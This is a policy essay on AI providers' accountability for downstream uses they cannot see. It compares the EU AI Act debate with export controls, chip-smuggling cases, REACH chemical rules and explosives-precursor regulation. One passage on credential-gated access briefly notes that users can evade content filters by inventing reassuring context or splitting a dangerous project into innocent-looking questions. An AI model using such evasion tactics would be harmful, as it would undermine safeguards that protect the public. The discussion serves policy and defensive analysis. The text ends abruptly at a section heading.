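# Whether AI model developers can be held accountable for uses they cannot observe

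## The claim that providers cannot manage downstream risk

General-purpose AI models can do many distinct tasks and have no single intended purpose. The same language model can summarise a contract, write computer code, answer a shop's customers or rank job applications. Few companies have the data, expertise and computing power to develop the leading models. A model's provider is the company that develops it and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in a particular setting or offers it to its own users there. A downstream developer is anyone who builds on or modifies another company's model.

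A general-purpose model can cause harm through organizations its provider has never heard of, such as when a bank's chatbot misinforms a borrower or a recruiter's software marks down good applicants. Providers and their trade associations argue that providers do not know what others do with their models, so the duty to manage the resulting risks should fall mainly on someone else. How much of this is true depends heavily on how the model reached its user.

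### How a model reaches its users

Providers reach users most directly through their own products. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI is both the developer of the model and the operator of the service.

Businesses often want to use a model inside their own software, so providers offer an API, an interface through which that software sends text to the model and receives its output. The model runs on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and the customer never holds a copy of it. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) described the usual terms at the time: a standard contract (at least for smaller customers), a charge for each request, and few if any checks on who the customer was or what it intended.

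Other companies may stand between a model's developer and its users. Amazon and Microsoft resell access to other companies' models through their clouds, alongside their own, so the reseller may be the one that knows the customer. A downstream developer may also build the model into an application and sell that. Cobbe and colleagues cite copywriting software that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for universities. A student sitting such an exam deals with the university, which deals with the software firm, and only the firm deals with Amazon.

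Providers can also transfer the model itself. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, distinguished access through an API from transfer of the "model object", the digital artefact that training produces. A bank that buys the object can run it on its own computers and fine-tune it (train it further) on its customer-service documents. If the provider instead publishes the trained parameters, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it and then run it without sending the provider any requests.

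Real arrangements are more varied than this. Engler and Renda counted seven configurations of the supply chain and warned that their list was incomplete. OpenAI, for example, had begun to let customers fine-tune a model through its API without giving them the model itself. The chains have also grown. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, searched public documents for their business relationships, and found about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, investors and data suppliers as well as customers. The real network is larger, because public documents leave out private deals.

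### The industry's case

Providers made their argument most fully in the dispute over the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 tied the heaviest duties to a system's intended purpose. AI for hiring, education or critical infrastructure, for example, counted as high-risk. The company that put such a system on the market would have to manage its risks, document and test it, and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements before sale. Engler and Renda read the draft to mean that developers of general-purpose models would usually, "perhaps almost always", escape the Act's oversight because the models had no intended purpose. A company that adapted such a model for hiring would then carry the duties alone.

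In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body of member-state governments), proposed to change that. Providers of general-purpose AI would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves if their systems might become part of a high-risk system. Nearly any general-purpose model might, so the proposal covered almost every provider except small and medium-sized companies.

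In September 2022, ten associations led by BSA, the trade association of the business software industry, replied with a statement urging the EU to reject the idea (BSA, 2022). They objected that it would abandon the principle of regulating AI according to risk, burden harmless systems with duties that were "virtually impossible and retroactive", damage open-source development, and hold back the adoption of AI in Europe. BSA's policy director, Matteo Quattrocchi, told the trade press that duties should instead go to whoever is best placed to mitigate the problem (Morrison, 2022, *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*).

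Individual companies explained why they thought compliance was impossible. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, collected their statements for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, though the quotations come from the companies' own documents. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems were not themselves high-risk and that several of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote in an open letter that it was impossible to comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. The US government sent the Council a paper making a similar argument. According to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 "by itself" was not high-risk, though it had capabilities that others could put to high-risk uses.

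The companies had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is still a good one. It goes roughly as follows. Under the Act, risk depends on use. A summarisation tool that is harmless in a newsletter may be dangerous in a courtroom. To assess the danger, someone has to know whom the output affects, what data goes in and who checks the result. The provider knows none of this when it releases the model, so it cannot test accuracy "in context". The deployer does know, or can find out. In law and economics, the duty in such a case should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can spot and reduce the risk most effectively, because a duty on anyone else only produces paperwork.

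Engler and Renda supported part of this claim, although they had funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was pressing for stricter duties on providers. They concluded that even a highly responsible and well-resourced provider could not anticipate and document every downstream use, let alone monitor how the system behaved once on the market, and that a separate assessment for each foreseeable use might be impossible.

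### The replies

A month after the industry statement, Access Now, European Digital Rights and eight other organisations (2022), in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*, asked the European Parliament to do what the industry had warned against and assign duties according to control, resources and capability. They pointed out that several hundred applications can be built on one model, and that a flaw in the model affects all of them. They argued that downstream companies cannot fix such a flaw because they generally do not control the model or know the reasoning behind its design. They accepted, however, that deployers should handle human oversight and testing for the specific use, especially where a use was too novel for the provider to have reasonably foreseen it.

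The most useful reply came from the Mozilla Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which took seriously the industry's premise that providers lack information about downstream uses, but showed that the companies using their models lack information too. Suppose company A wants to summarise job applicants' writing samples. It uses company B's model through an API and fine-tunes it on samples from earlier applicants. Company B is unlikely to know exactly what A is doing and has no access to A's fine-tuning data, so it cannot test the system for hiring or design the human oversight. But company A has probably never seen B's training data or the model's design specifications, which may be trade secrets. If ignorance excuses B, it also excuses A, and nobody is accountable to the applicants. Mozilla proposed giving each company the duties it could meet, with lighter treatment for open-source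 models whose documentation is public.

Mozilla also noticed that the Council's drafts let a provider escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The May 2022 version denied this exemption to providers with sufficient reason to expect misuse, and required providers to act if they discovered "statistically significant trends" of misuse. These conditions give providers some reason not to look for misuse.

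Muller, in a statement to the German Bundestag, challenged this premise. EU product-safety law already requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable use". Given how much these systems can do, Muller thought it fair to ask their providers to try to foresee likely uses and classify the systems accordingly.

In its December 2022 position, the Council left the Commission to decide later which rules should apply to general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had already appeared by then, and deferral became hard to sustain. Industry associations kept making their case. In September 2023, CCIA Europe led fifteen of them in asking that the rules cover only high-risk applications, not the underlying technology, and a further *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) followed in November. The EU did not accept that limit in the Act it adopted in 2024. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation,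 describes the Act as having three layers of responsible parties: model providers, system providers and deployers. Model providers have their own duties, which are stricter for models that may pose systemic risk. The Act identifies those models largely by the amount of computation used to train them.

Legislators refused to exempt providers, but this is not clearly a defeat for the industry's premise, because they also declined to make a model's provider run the conformity assessment for every hiring tool that someone might build on it. *General-purpose AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, stresses that the duties on models are distinct from those on AI systems.

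### Three claims in one

The statement that providers cannot manage downstream risk combines three claims that need separate tests:

1. Providers cannot foresee what others will do with their models.
2. Providers cannot see what others are doing with them.
3. Providers cannot act on it.

Foresight means anticipating kinds of use before supplying a model. Engler and Renda are surely right that no provider can list every use, but it would be strange to require a complete list. A company that sells a model for processing text can expect somebody to use it on job applications, even without knowing who its customers will be. Engler and Renda also suggested that "multi-purpose" would be a better label for many of these systems, since developers know a good deal about the tasks they train them for (DeepMind counted 604 for its Gato model). OpenAI showed this kind of foresight in 2022, when it wrote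 that others could employ GPT-3 in high-risk uses.

How a model is supplied matters most for whether its provider can see particular uses afterwards. API requests pass through computers that the provider or its partner controls, but requests to a downloaded model don't. The claim "we cannot see what people do with it" can therefore be true of downloaded copies even when it is false of the same model offered through an API.

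A provider doesn't always need to observe a use to limit it, and observing misuse doesn't always allow a developer to stop it. A provider can train a model to refuse certain requests, or hold back a feature, without observing any particular customer. The developer of an open-weight model may learn from the news how someone misused it and have no way to stop them. Engler and Renda noted in 2022 that a provider with an API can disable a user's access, while an open-source developer cannot. In the same white paper to EU officials in which it argued about GPT-3's risk category, OpenAI described measures against misuse and a practice of releasing products under stringent restrictions that it then gradually relaxed. These steps manage downstream risk in the ordinary sense, but they don't meet all of the French proposal's demands, since a provider that can block a spammer still can't certify that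 a bank's hiring tool is accurate.

Much of the rhetoric of 2022 moved from the claim that providers do not know what their models will be used for to the claim that they cannot meet *any* of the requirements, as Microsoft's letter did. Providers do need to know the setting in which a system will be used to test it for that setting, but they mostly do not need this knowledge to document how the model was developed or to secure it against attack.

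### Accountability and its horizon

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Cobbe and colleagues took this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who analysed accountability in terms of an actor, a forum and possible consequences. A provider, as the actor, might give information about its model to a regulator, as the forum. The regulator weighs this account and may then fine the provider or demand a design change.

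Blame, unlike accountability, is a judgement that someone did wrong. People often reach that judgement without any forum, and an actor can answer fully to a forum without being blamed. Liability is a legal obligation to make good a harm, usually with money. It is one consequence an actor may face, but a regulator can also order a redesign where nobody owes damages. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay without having been careless.

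A provider's claim that it could not have known about a use is a defence against blame and sometimes against liability. But a forum can still question that account, asking what the provider tried to find out and why it supplied the model on terms that left it ignorant.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh nevertheless took providers' ignorance of downstream uses seriously. They used the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. Its position depends on the actor and the chain, but a company generally knows the parties it deals with directly, may know whom those parties deal with in turn, and may know nothing further. The chain may also change with the input. For example, when one service detects a face in a video, it triggers a request to another company's recognition service, which sets off an alert in a third company's system. Different footage would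 not have set off this sequence.

From this they concluded that in many chains no single actor knows enough about both how a model was made and how people use it to assess its risks. They therefore doubted whether risk management was the right basis for laws such as the AI Act, a doubt that should worry regulators more than providers. Checks on customers' identity and purpose, like those banks carry out, would help providers see further along the chain. Technical monitoring of use would also help, but it would again reach only a step or two.

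The same paper contains the best counterargument to the industry's case. In the mid-1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that software vendors demanded strong property rights over their programs while disclaiming responsibility for what the programs did. Those vendors lost most of their control over a program once they shipped it on disk, but a provider that offers a model through an API keeps the model. Its service contract reserves the right to dictate how customers use the model and to change or withdraw it at will, and the API lets the provider enforce those terms. Cobbe and colleagues argued that providers' control now extends well past the point of supply, while their contracts disclaim legal accountability for what happens after it.

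Their evidence also suggests that providers partly choose how much they see of downstream use. Providers asked new customers few questions, yet some used those customers' input data and real-world applications to test and refine their models. A company that can learn from its customers' traffic to improve its product has a weak case for claiming that it cannot observe that traffic. Contracts and privacy law may well forbid it to look, but those rules are open to debate.

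### Five kinds of visibility

A provider may know five things about a distant use: who the customer is, what purpose the customer declared, the pattern of the customer's transactions, the content of those transactions, and the outcome. It may know some of these but not others. For example, a software firm might build a customer-service assistant on a provider's API and sell it to a retail bank, whose customers use it to ask about cards and payments.

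The provider knows the software firm as an account holder with a means of payment. How much more it knows depends on how carefully it checked. The bank is two steps away, and the provider may not learn its name unless the firm passes it on. The people typing are three steps away, and for each of them the provider sees at most an identifier that the firm uses to tell users apart.

A provider knows only what a bank tells it about the purpose of an assistant, if it asks at all. The bank might honestly answer "customer service" and later have the assistant advise people on whether they qualify for a loan. The original declaration would then be incomplete, but nothing in it would change.

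A provider can hardly avoid knowing the pattern of transactions, because it charges by use. It can see how many requests arrive, when they arrive, how long they are and which model they go to. This information would reveal a sudden tenfold rise in requests at three in the morning, but not a slow shift from questions about lost cards to questions about loan applications, since both appear as short requests during office hours.

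The content of requests is far more revealing. Each request contains the customer's question and usually the firm's standing instructions to the model, which may name the bank and describe the job in detail. The provider might therefore learn more about the bank's purpose from one request than from the firm's sign-up form. The provider's computers must process this text to answer it, so the provider has access to it for at least that moment, though it may not store the text or have any person or program examine it. Even the full text shows only part of the system, because the firm's software may look up account records elsewhere or change the model's answer before the customer reads it.

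The provider may also never learn the outcome. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has ninety days to dispute a fraudulent payment, and she misses the real deadline. The provider's computers processed her question and the answer, but the exchange looked like thousands of others. The provider would have needed to know the bank's rules to recognise the error, and what she did next to recognise the harm. It will find out if she complains to the bank, the bank complains to the software firm, and the firm tells the provider. If she blames herself for missing the deadline and doesn't complain, the bank won't find out either.

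## End-user declarations: asking the buyer who will use it and for what

The simplest way for a supplier to learn about a use it cannot observe is to ask the buyer. An end-user declaration is a buyer's signed statement of who will use a good and for what. Exporters of weapons-related chemicals and advanced machinery have long collected such statements, and EU sellers of explosives ingredients collect something similar from their business customers. If a declaration is true, it can give the supplier the first two kinds of visibility, the customer's identity and its purpose.

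### A certificate for a chemical

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 3 covers chemicals with large commercial uses, such as triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and cement but is also an ingredient of nitrogen mustard. US federal regulations (eCFR) forbid exports of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty. Exporters with an end-use certificate may send Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries.

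Suppose an American company receives an order for triethanolamine from a cosmetics maker in such a country. Under the eCFR's *End-Use Certificate reporting requirements under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the buyer must first get a certificate from its own government, usually from the foreign ministry. It has to state:

1. that the buyer will use the chemicals only for purposes the Convention allows;
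2. that they will not pass to other users or other uses;
3. their types and quantities;
4. their specific end use;
5. the name and full address of each end user.

Once the buyer gives the certificate to the exporter, the exporter can ship if it also has any export licence it needs. The exporter sends a copy of the certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, within seven days after the export. One certificate can cover several shipments, up to the total quantity it states.

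The treaty has nearly the same list, in the text that Acts Online reproduces. It also required member states to consider, after five years, whether they needed further measures. When the OPCW, which runs the treaty, took up that question, it reminded members of their existing duty to obtain certificates.

A government's signature is more reliable than a buyer's, because the government can inspect the factory and risks diplomatic damage if the statement is false. The signature is least reliable in the most worrying case, when the importing government itself wants chemical weapons and is vouching for its own intentions. The American certificate rule also doesn't require anyone to visit the factory, and BIS may not see the certificate until after the chemical has left port.

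### Warning signs and what counts as knowledge

Most American exports need no certificate from a foreign ministry. The legality of selling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, often depends on what the seller knew about the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains how exporters should behave under that standard in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*.

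An exporter that has noticed nothing odd may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. The duty to ask questions begins with a red flag, and BIS gives 29 examples. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, a customer turning down routine training, and a freight company listed as the final destination. Newer examples concern the chip industry. In one, a distributor with no factory orders customised chipmaking equipment, so the seller cannot tell who will own it. Under another example, cloud companies that help certain foreign customers train a powerful AI model should ask whether the customer means to export it. That example accompanies the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS has since said it will not enforce.

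Once a red flag appears, the exporter must ask about the use, the user and the destination, and then reassess the sale. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should drop the sale or disclose everything it knows to BIS, for instance in a licence application. If it ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known about the problem.

"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is so or will happen, according to the definition quoted by the law firm MassPoint PLLC. Officials can infer it from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. BIS calls this avoidance "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. Such a policy would not protect the company and would usually count against it. What one employee knows can also count as the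 company's knowledge.

BIS's rule is better than the one in the EU Council's drafts of the AI Act, which gave providers some reason not to look for misuse. It still leaves a gap, because it forbids firms to cut off information that reaches them "in the normal course of business", and a firm largely decides what its normal course of business is. A company selling industrial lasers can hardly avoid discussing installation with the buyer, but a model provider that takes a credit card number under a standard contract has no such conversation. The provider would see few red flags at sign-up, even if it had not blinded itself in BIS's sense.

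### How often anyone checks

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS can check on goods after they ship. A specialist searches shipping, licensing and intelligence records for risky transactions. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company and arranges a visit. An officer then goes to the site, tries to account for the goods and recommends a rating. The rating is "favorable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of misuse or diversion, and "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company. Companies rated "unfavorable" or "unverified" should go on a watch list.

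Few shipments are checked this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, but only 54 checks took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or more than 500 for each pre-shipment check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) audited exports to China and Hong Kong and found that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items shipped there each year.

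There are also few people to do the checking. Newsday reported that a Senate committee found BIS had eleven export control officers worldwide, though BIS has since been hiring enforcement staff. Some of the people who do checks have a conflict of interest. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Commerce employees who promote American exports to a foreign firearms distributor may later have to inspect that distributor.

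The inspector general's figures on Russia and Belarus give some idea of how often buyers fail a check. BIS carried out 676 checks relating mainly to those countries in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

Neither the government nor anyone else knows how often buyers lie in their declarations. The 6 percent figure does not measure this. BIS tries to check suspicious shipments, which should push the figure up, but it chooses them haphazardly. Most of the specialists whom the auditors interviewed did not know or use the bureau's main targeting guidelines. One looked at transactions from the past year, while another went back five years. None had made a risk assessment, and they relied heavily on manual searches through millions of records. The 94 unverified cases could include anything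 from a firm that moved offices to a front company. A favourable rating shows only where the goods were on the day of a visit that the buyer may have known about in advance.

A failed check also does not always lead to action. The auditors found that specialists did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable rating, or finish the required follow-up after an unverified one. Of 290 Russia and Belarus cases that BIS opened in the period, only seven had closed. A case generally takes four to five years.

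### Nvidia's smuggled chips

These weaknesses drew public attention in the case of AI chips. Nvidia designs the leading chips for training and running AI models, and the US government restricts sales of advanced ones to China. Like a model provider, Nvidia may be several steps from the end user. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the supply chain is very complicated and that Nvidia sells to computer companies, which assemble its chips with other firms' parts (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The assembled servers may then change hands again.

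After a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, the computer company Gigabyte said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Even an honest declaration from the first buyer would not have settled where the server ended up, because a buyer can only declare its own plans, which can change.

Other cases involve alleged deceit. In March 2026, according to BIS's annual report, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charge is true, one of the seller's own directors knew where the servers were going, so the problem was not that the seller couldn't see past its customer.

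The case that brought Huang to the Senate concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline in November. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The departments did not publish the result of the inspection, and they did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing in their statement.

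Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's ban, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The imports don't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because other companies sell machines containing its chips, or that the chips went to China. Megaspeed says that it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Still, Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not stop Megaspeed from getting the chips.

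Huang conceded to senators that computers with Nvidia's chips are being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang was more careful in the written testimony, writing that, as far as Huang believed, Nvidia had sent no restricted chips to buyers it believed were passing them on to China or about to do so (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Huang had not believed that Megaspeed was doing this or about to.

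The test in the export rules is broader than belief, because a company can be aware of a high probability that a customer is smuggling and still sincerely not believe it. So the senators need to find out what information reached Nvidia and what it did next. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. Such questioning is accountability in Bovens's sense, even if Nvidia never saw a diverted server.

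Huang also testified that no company alone can stop smuggling. He is surely right, but Nvidia could do a good deal without tracing every chip. It has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence, which it says helps to detect smuggling. In November 2026 it reportedly blocked server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new American controls, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Such a block also affects honest buyers in those countries, because Nvidia cannot tell them apart from dishonest ones.

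### When the user wants the supplier to know

In export control, a buyer with bad intentions who told the truth would be refused the goods. But REACH, the EU chemicals regulation that took effect in 2007, gives most users a reason to be honest.

Suppose a furniture workshop buys a solvent and applies it by brush in a small room, but the manufacturer has perhaps assessed it only for use in closed industrial machines. Under REACH, the workshop has the right to tell its supplier in writing how it uses the solvent, in enough detail for a safety assessment. If the supplier is a distributor, it must pass the description up the supply chain. The manufacturer must then assess the use if the solvent requires a safety assessment (broadly, if the manufacturer makes ten tonnes or more a year). If the solvent is also hazardous, the manufacturer writes an "exposure scenario", which sets conditions for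 safe use, such as ventilation or gloves, and sends it back down the chain.

The manufacturer can also decline to support the use because of the danger to health or the environment, but it must give its reasons in writing to the workshop and to the European Chemicals Agency. The workshop can then stop, look for another supplier or, in most cases, assess the use itself and report it to the agency. A user that wants to keep its process secret can also do its own assessment.

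Under this rule, a supplier that didn't know about a use has to deal with it once somebody tells it. The rule would fit the hiring example in Mozilla's paper on the AI Act quite well. Company A wants to use company B's model to summarise applicants' writing samples. A would describe this plan to B, and B would have to say under what conditions its model was suitable, or that it wasn't. B could no longer claim not to know about that use, and A would get information about the model that it otherwise lacks.

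One difficulty is the number of uses. Engler and Renda doubted that a provider could assess each foreseeable use separately, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, likewise think that an upstream developer is unlikely to predict or mitigate the risks of every modification. They warn that duties on upstream developers could make those developers overly restrictive, and a provider with a duty to assess uses might well refuse any that looked troublesome. Under REACH, the number of uses is made manageable partly by grouping them into standard categories, so that one scenario covers many workshops.

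The other difficulty is harder to get around. A chemist can use the size of the room and the amount of solvent to estimate how much vapour a worker will breathe. But whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends on company A's data and on how its recruiters use the summaries, and B would learn little about either from a written description. So the REACH model could work for broad conditions of use, such as "do not rely on this without human review", but would probably fail as a substitute for A's own testing.

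REACH also does nothing to prevent deliberate poisoning, because a poisoner is unlikely to tell the manufacturer about the intended use. AI providers face the same problem as exporters with the misuse that worries governments most, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because people planning it are unlikely to declare it.

### Asking the users of AI models

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it used a process similar to export licensing. Developers joined a waiting list and needed the company's approval before launching an application to the public. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. A year later, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Individual review gave OpenAI a stated purpose for each application, but it requires staff in proportion to the number of customers, and even careful reviewers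 can assess only the planned use.

Developers brought back identity checks as their models grew more capable. These know-your-customer checks, whose name and method come from banking, verify who a customer is and sometimes what it intends to use the model for. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through the API.

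Trusted-access programmes go further and give vetted users abilities that the provider withholds from the public. They make most sense in cybersecurity, where a defender looking for flaws in a company's software makes much the same requests as an attacker. OpenAI started such a programme for security work in February 2026. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it would offer less restricted models to vetted life-science institutions.

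Export law gives providers another reason to find out who is using their models. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can itself be a controlled export and that the company offering the model is probably the exporter. The Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers, and each produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. Whether such an answer needs a licence depends on the recipient's nationality and location, both of which users can falsify. The same text might lawfully go to a Canadian in Canada but not to a Russian in Russia. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a provider could be liable even when a user tricked the model.

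Providers can check identity at sign-up, but most people ask nothing that would justify demanding a passport. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes making the check depend on the model's answer. For example, a vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so does somebody who wants to alter a virus to escape immunity. A filter can't distinguish between them from the text alone. A malicious user can invent a reassuring context, or split a dangerous project into many questions that each look innocent.

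Under Wybitul's scheme, the provider and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and attach a credential to each. Basic biology stays open to everyone. Instructions for gene editing might need a one-time identity check, which would cost less than $2 per user. The question about surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to answer, a program identifies the answer's category and checks the user's credentials. If the right one is missing, the system can refuse and say which credential is needed. In doubtful cases, it can answer and keep a closer record.

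The difficult part is sorting the model's answers by level of access. A provider could train a separate model for each level, which would be secure but impractical with dozens of versions. It could confine each sensitive subject to its own module inside the model and detect when that module switches on, but nobody has tested this. The realistic choice for now is to adapt the filters that providers already use, though these are often less capable than the models they guard, and a clever user can exploit that.

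The scheme would inconvenience few people. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries, not far above the roughly 0.5 percent that one existing filter refuses by mistake. The loss of privacy is more serious, since the provider would hold people's real names next to their most sensitive questions. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could lose access unless the provider approved them by hand. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so useful for harmless work that no sensible category of restricted questions would include it.

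Checking credentials is an improvement on a bare declaration, because a credential is harder to fake than a story typed into a chat window. But a credential is evidence of training and employment, not of intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. That scientist would have passed any such check.

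Credentials and declarations are good at putting a name to a transaction and giving the authorities somebody to punish. BIS imposed or helped to obtain about $324 million in penalties in 2025, and exporters' and buyers' forms and correspondence make such cases easier to prove. Similarly, a person who has shown a passport to an AI provider is easier to trace after an attack and probably less likely to attempt one.

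End-user declarations do much less about onward transfer. An inspector can look for a server that has been passed on, but a verified biologist can paste a model's answer into an email in seconds. An AI provider is better placed than an exporter to check the customer's own use. An exporter has to send an officer abroad to find out whether a buyer's statement still holds, while a provider that keeps its model on its own computers receives every new request. If a customer declared that it was building a shopping assistant and its traffic is full of questions about breaking into hospital networks, the provider has both the declaration and the requests that contradict it.

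## Monitoring precursor chemicals: watching a few critical inputs

A precursor is a substance with lawful uses that is also an ingredient of a drug, explosive or chemical weapon. People who sell precursors have much the same problem as AI providers, since a garden centre cannot see what its customers do with the fertiliser they buy. Governments have responded by selecting a small number of ingredients and requiring everyone who sells them to look out for unusual orders. The seller is accountable for the sale, which it can observe, and the police deal with what happens afterwards.

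### The EU's rules on explosives ingredients

Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). The EU already restricted the ingredients by law but concluded that criminals were still getting them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) set stricter rules, which have applied since February 2021.

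As adopted, the regulation lists eighteen substances. Nine are "restricted", meaning private individuals may not buy or possess them above a set concentration. For example, anyone may have sulphuric acid of up to 15 percent by weight. A member state may license individuals to have it at up to 40 percent, but no private person may have anything stronger. Member states may not issue licences for five of the restricted substances. The other nine substances, which include acetone (used as nail-varnish remover), stay on open sale, but sellers must report suspicious orders.

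Where it can, the EU sets concentration limits at which a product still does its ordinary job but is much less useful for making a bomb, so most customers never notice the rule.

An individual who wants a stronger product has to apply to the authorities for a licence and explain why they need it. The authorities consider whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A licence lasts three years at most, and the seller records each purchase on it. Most member states have decided not to issue licences.

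Businesses need no licence to buy these chemicals, but the seller must check their orders. If a metal-finishing workshop orders strong sulphuric acid, the seller must ask for proof of identity from the person placing the order, as well as the firm's trade, address and tax number, and what it wants the acid for. The seller can use a standard form, on which the customer promises to use the product only for the stated purpose and to pass it on only to buyers who make a similar declaration. The seller must then judge whether the stated use fits the trade. A metal finisher plausibly needs the acid, but a hairdresser probably doesn't. After one check the seller need not ask again for a year, unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones. The seller must keep the records for 18 months and show them to inspectors or police on request.

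This is more demanding than the American export rule, which lets a seller who has noticed nothing odd take the customer's word. The EU seller must first ask the customer and then consider the answer.

If an order looks wrong, the seller must send the authorities a suspicious-transaction report. The European Union gives five typical signs:

- the customer is unclear about the intended use;
- the customer seems unfamiliar with that use or can't plausibly explain it;
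- the quantities, combinations or concentrations are unusual for legitimate use;
- the customer won't prove identity, address or business status;
- the customer insists on an odd method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The seller must report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Each member state runs a contact point that takes reports day and night. The seller may fill or refuse the order, but must report it either way. It must also report any significant theft or disappearance of stock.

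A seller who never becomes suspicious can never miss this deadline, but the regulation also requires sellers to have "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" procedures for spotting suspicious orders. Sellers must be able to show inspectors that their sales staff know which products contain listed substances. A shop that has trained nobody is therefore in breach even if it never sells to a bomber.

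Online marketplaces are the closest parallel here to AI providers, because they connect strangers and never handle the goods. The European Union requires them to tell sellers about the rules, help sellers comply (by offering a tool for checking licences, for instance), run procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and report those transactions within the same 24 hours. They don't have to check customers' identities or ask about intended uses. Under the regulation, they also have no general duty to monitor, and a marketplace with reasonable procedures is not liable for a transaction it missed.

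This seems a sensible way to treat any supplier that can see only part of what happens. The marketplace must account for how it monitors activity, even though it can't see everything. Under a similar rule, an AI provider would have to explain what it had done to detect harmful uses.

It is hard to say whether the regulation has stopped any bombs. The European Commission was still evaluating it in November 2025. Member states count suspicious-transaction reports each year, but a rise could mean that there are more plots, that staff are better trained or that shopkeepers are more nervous. The evidence on drug precursor controls is much better, because a shortage of ingredients shows up in the price and purity of what dealers sell.

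### Drug ingredients in international and American law

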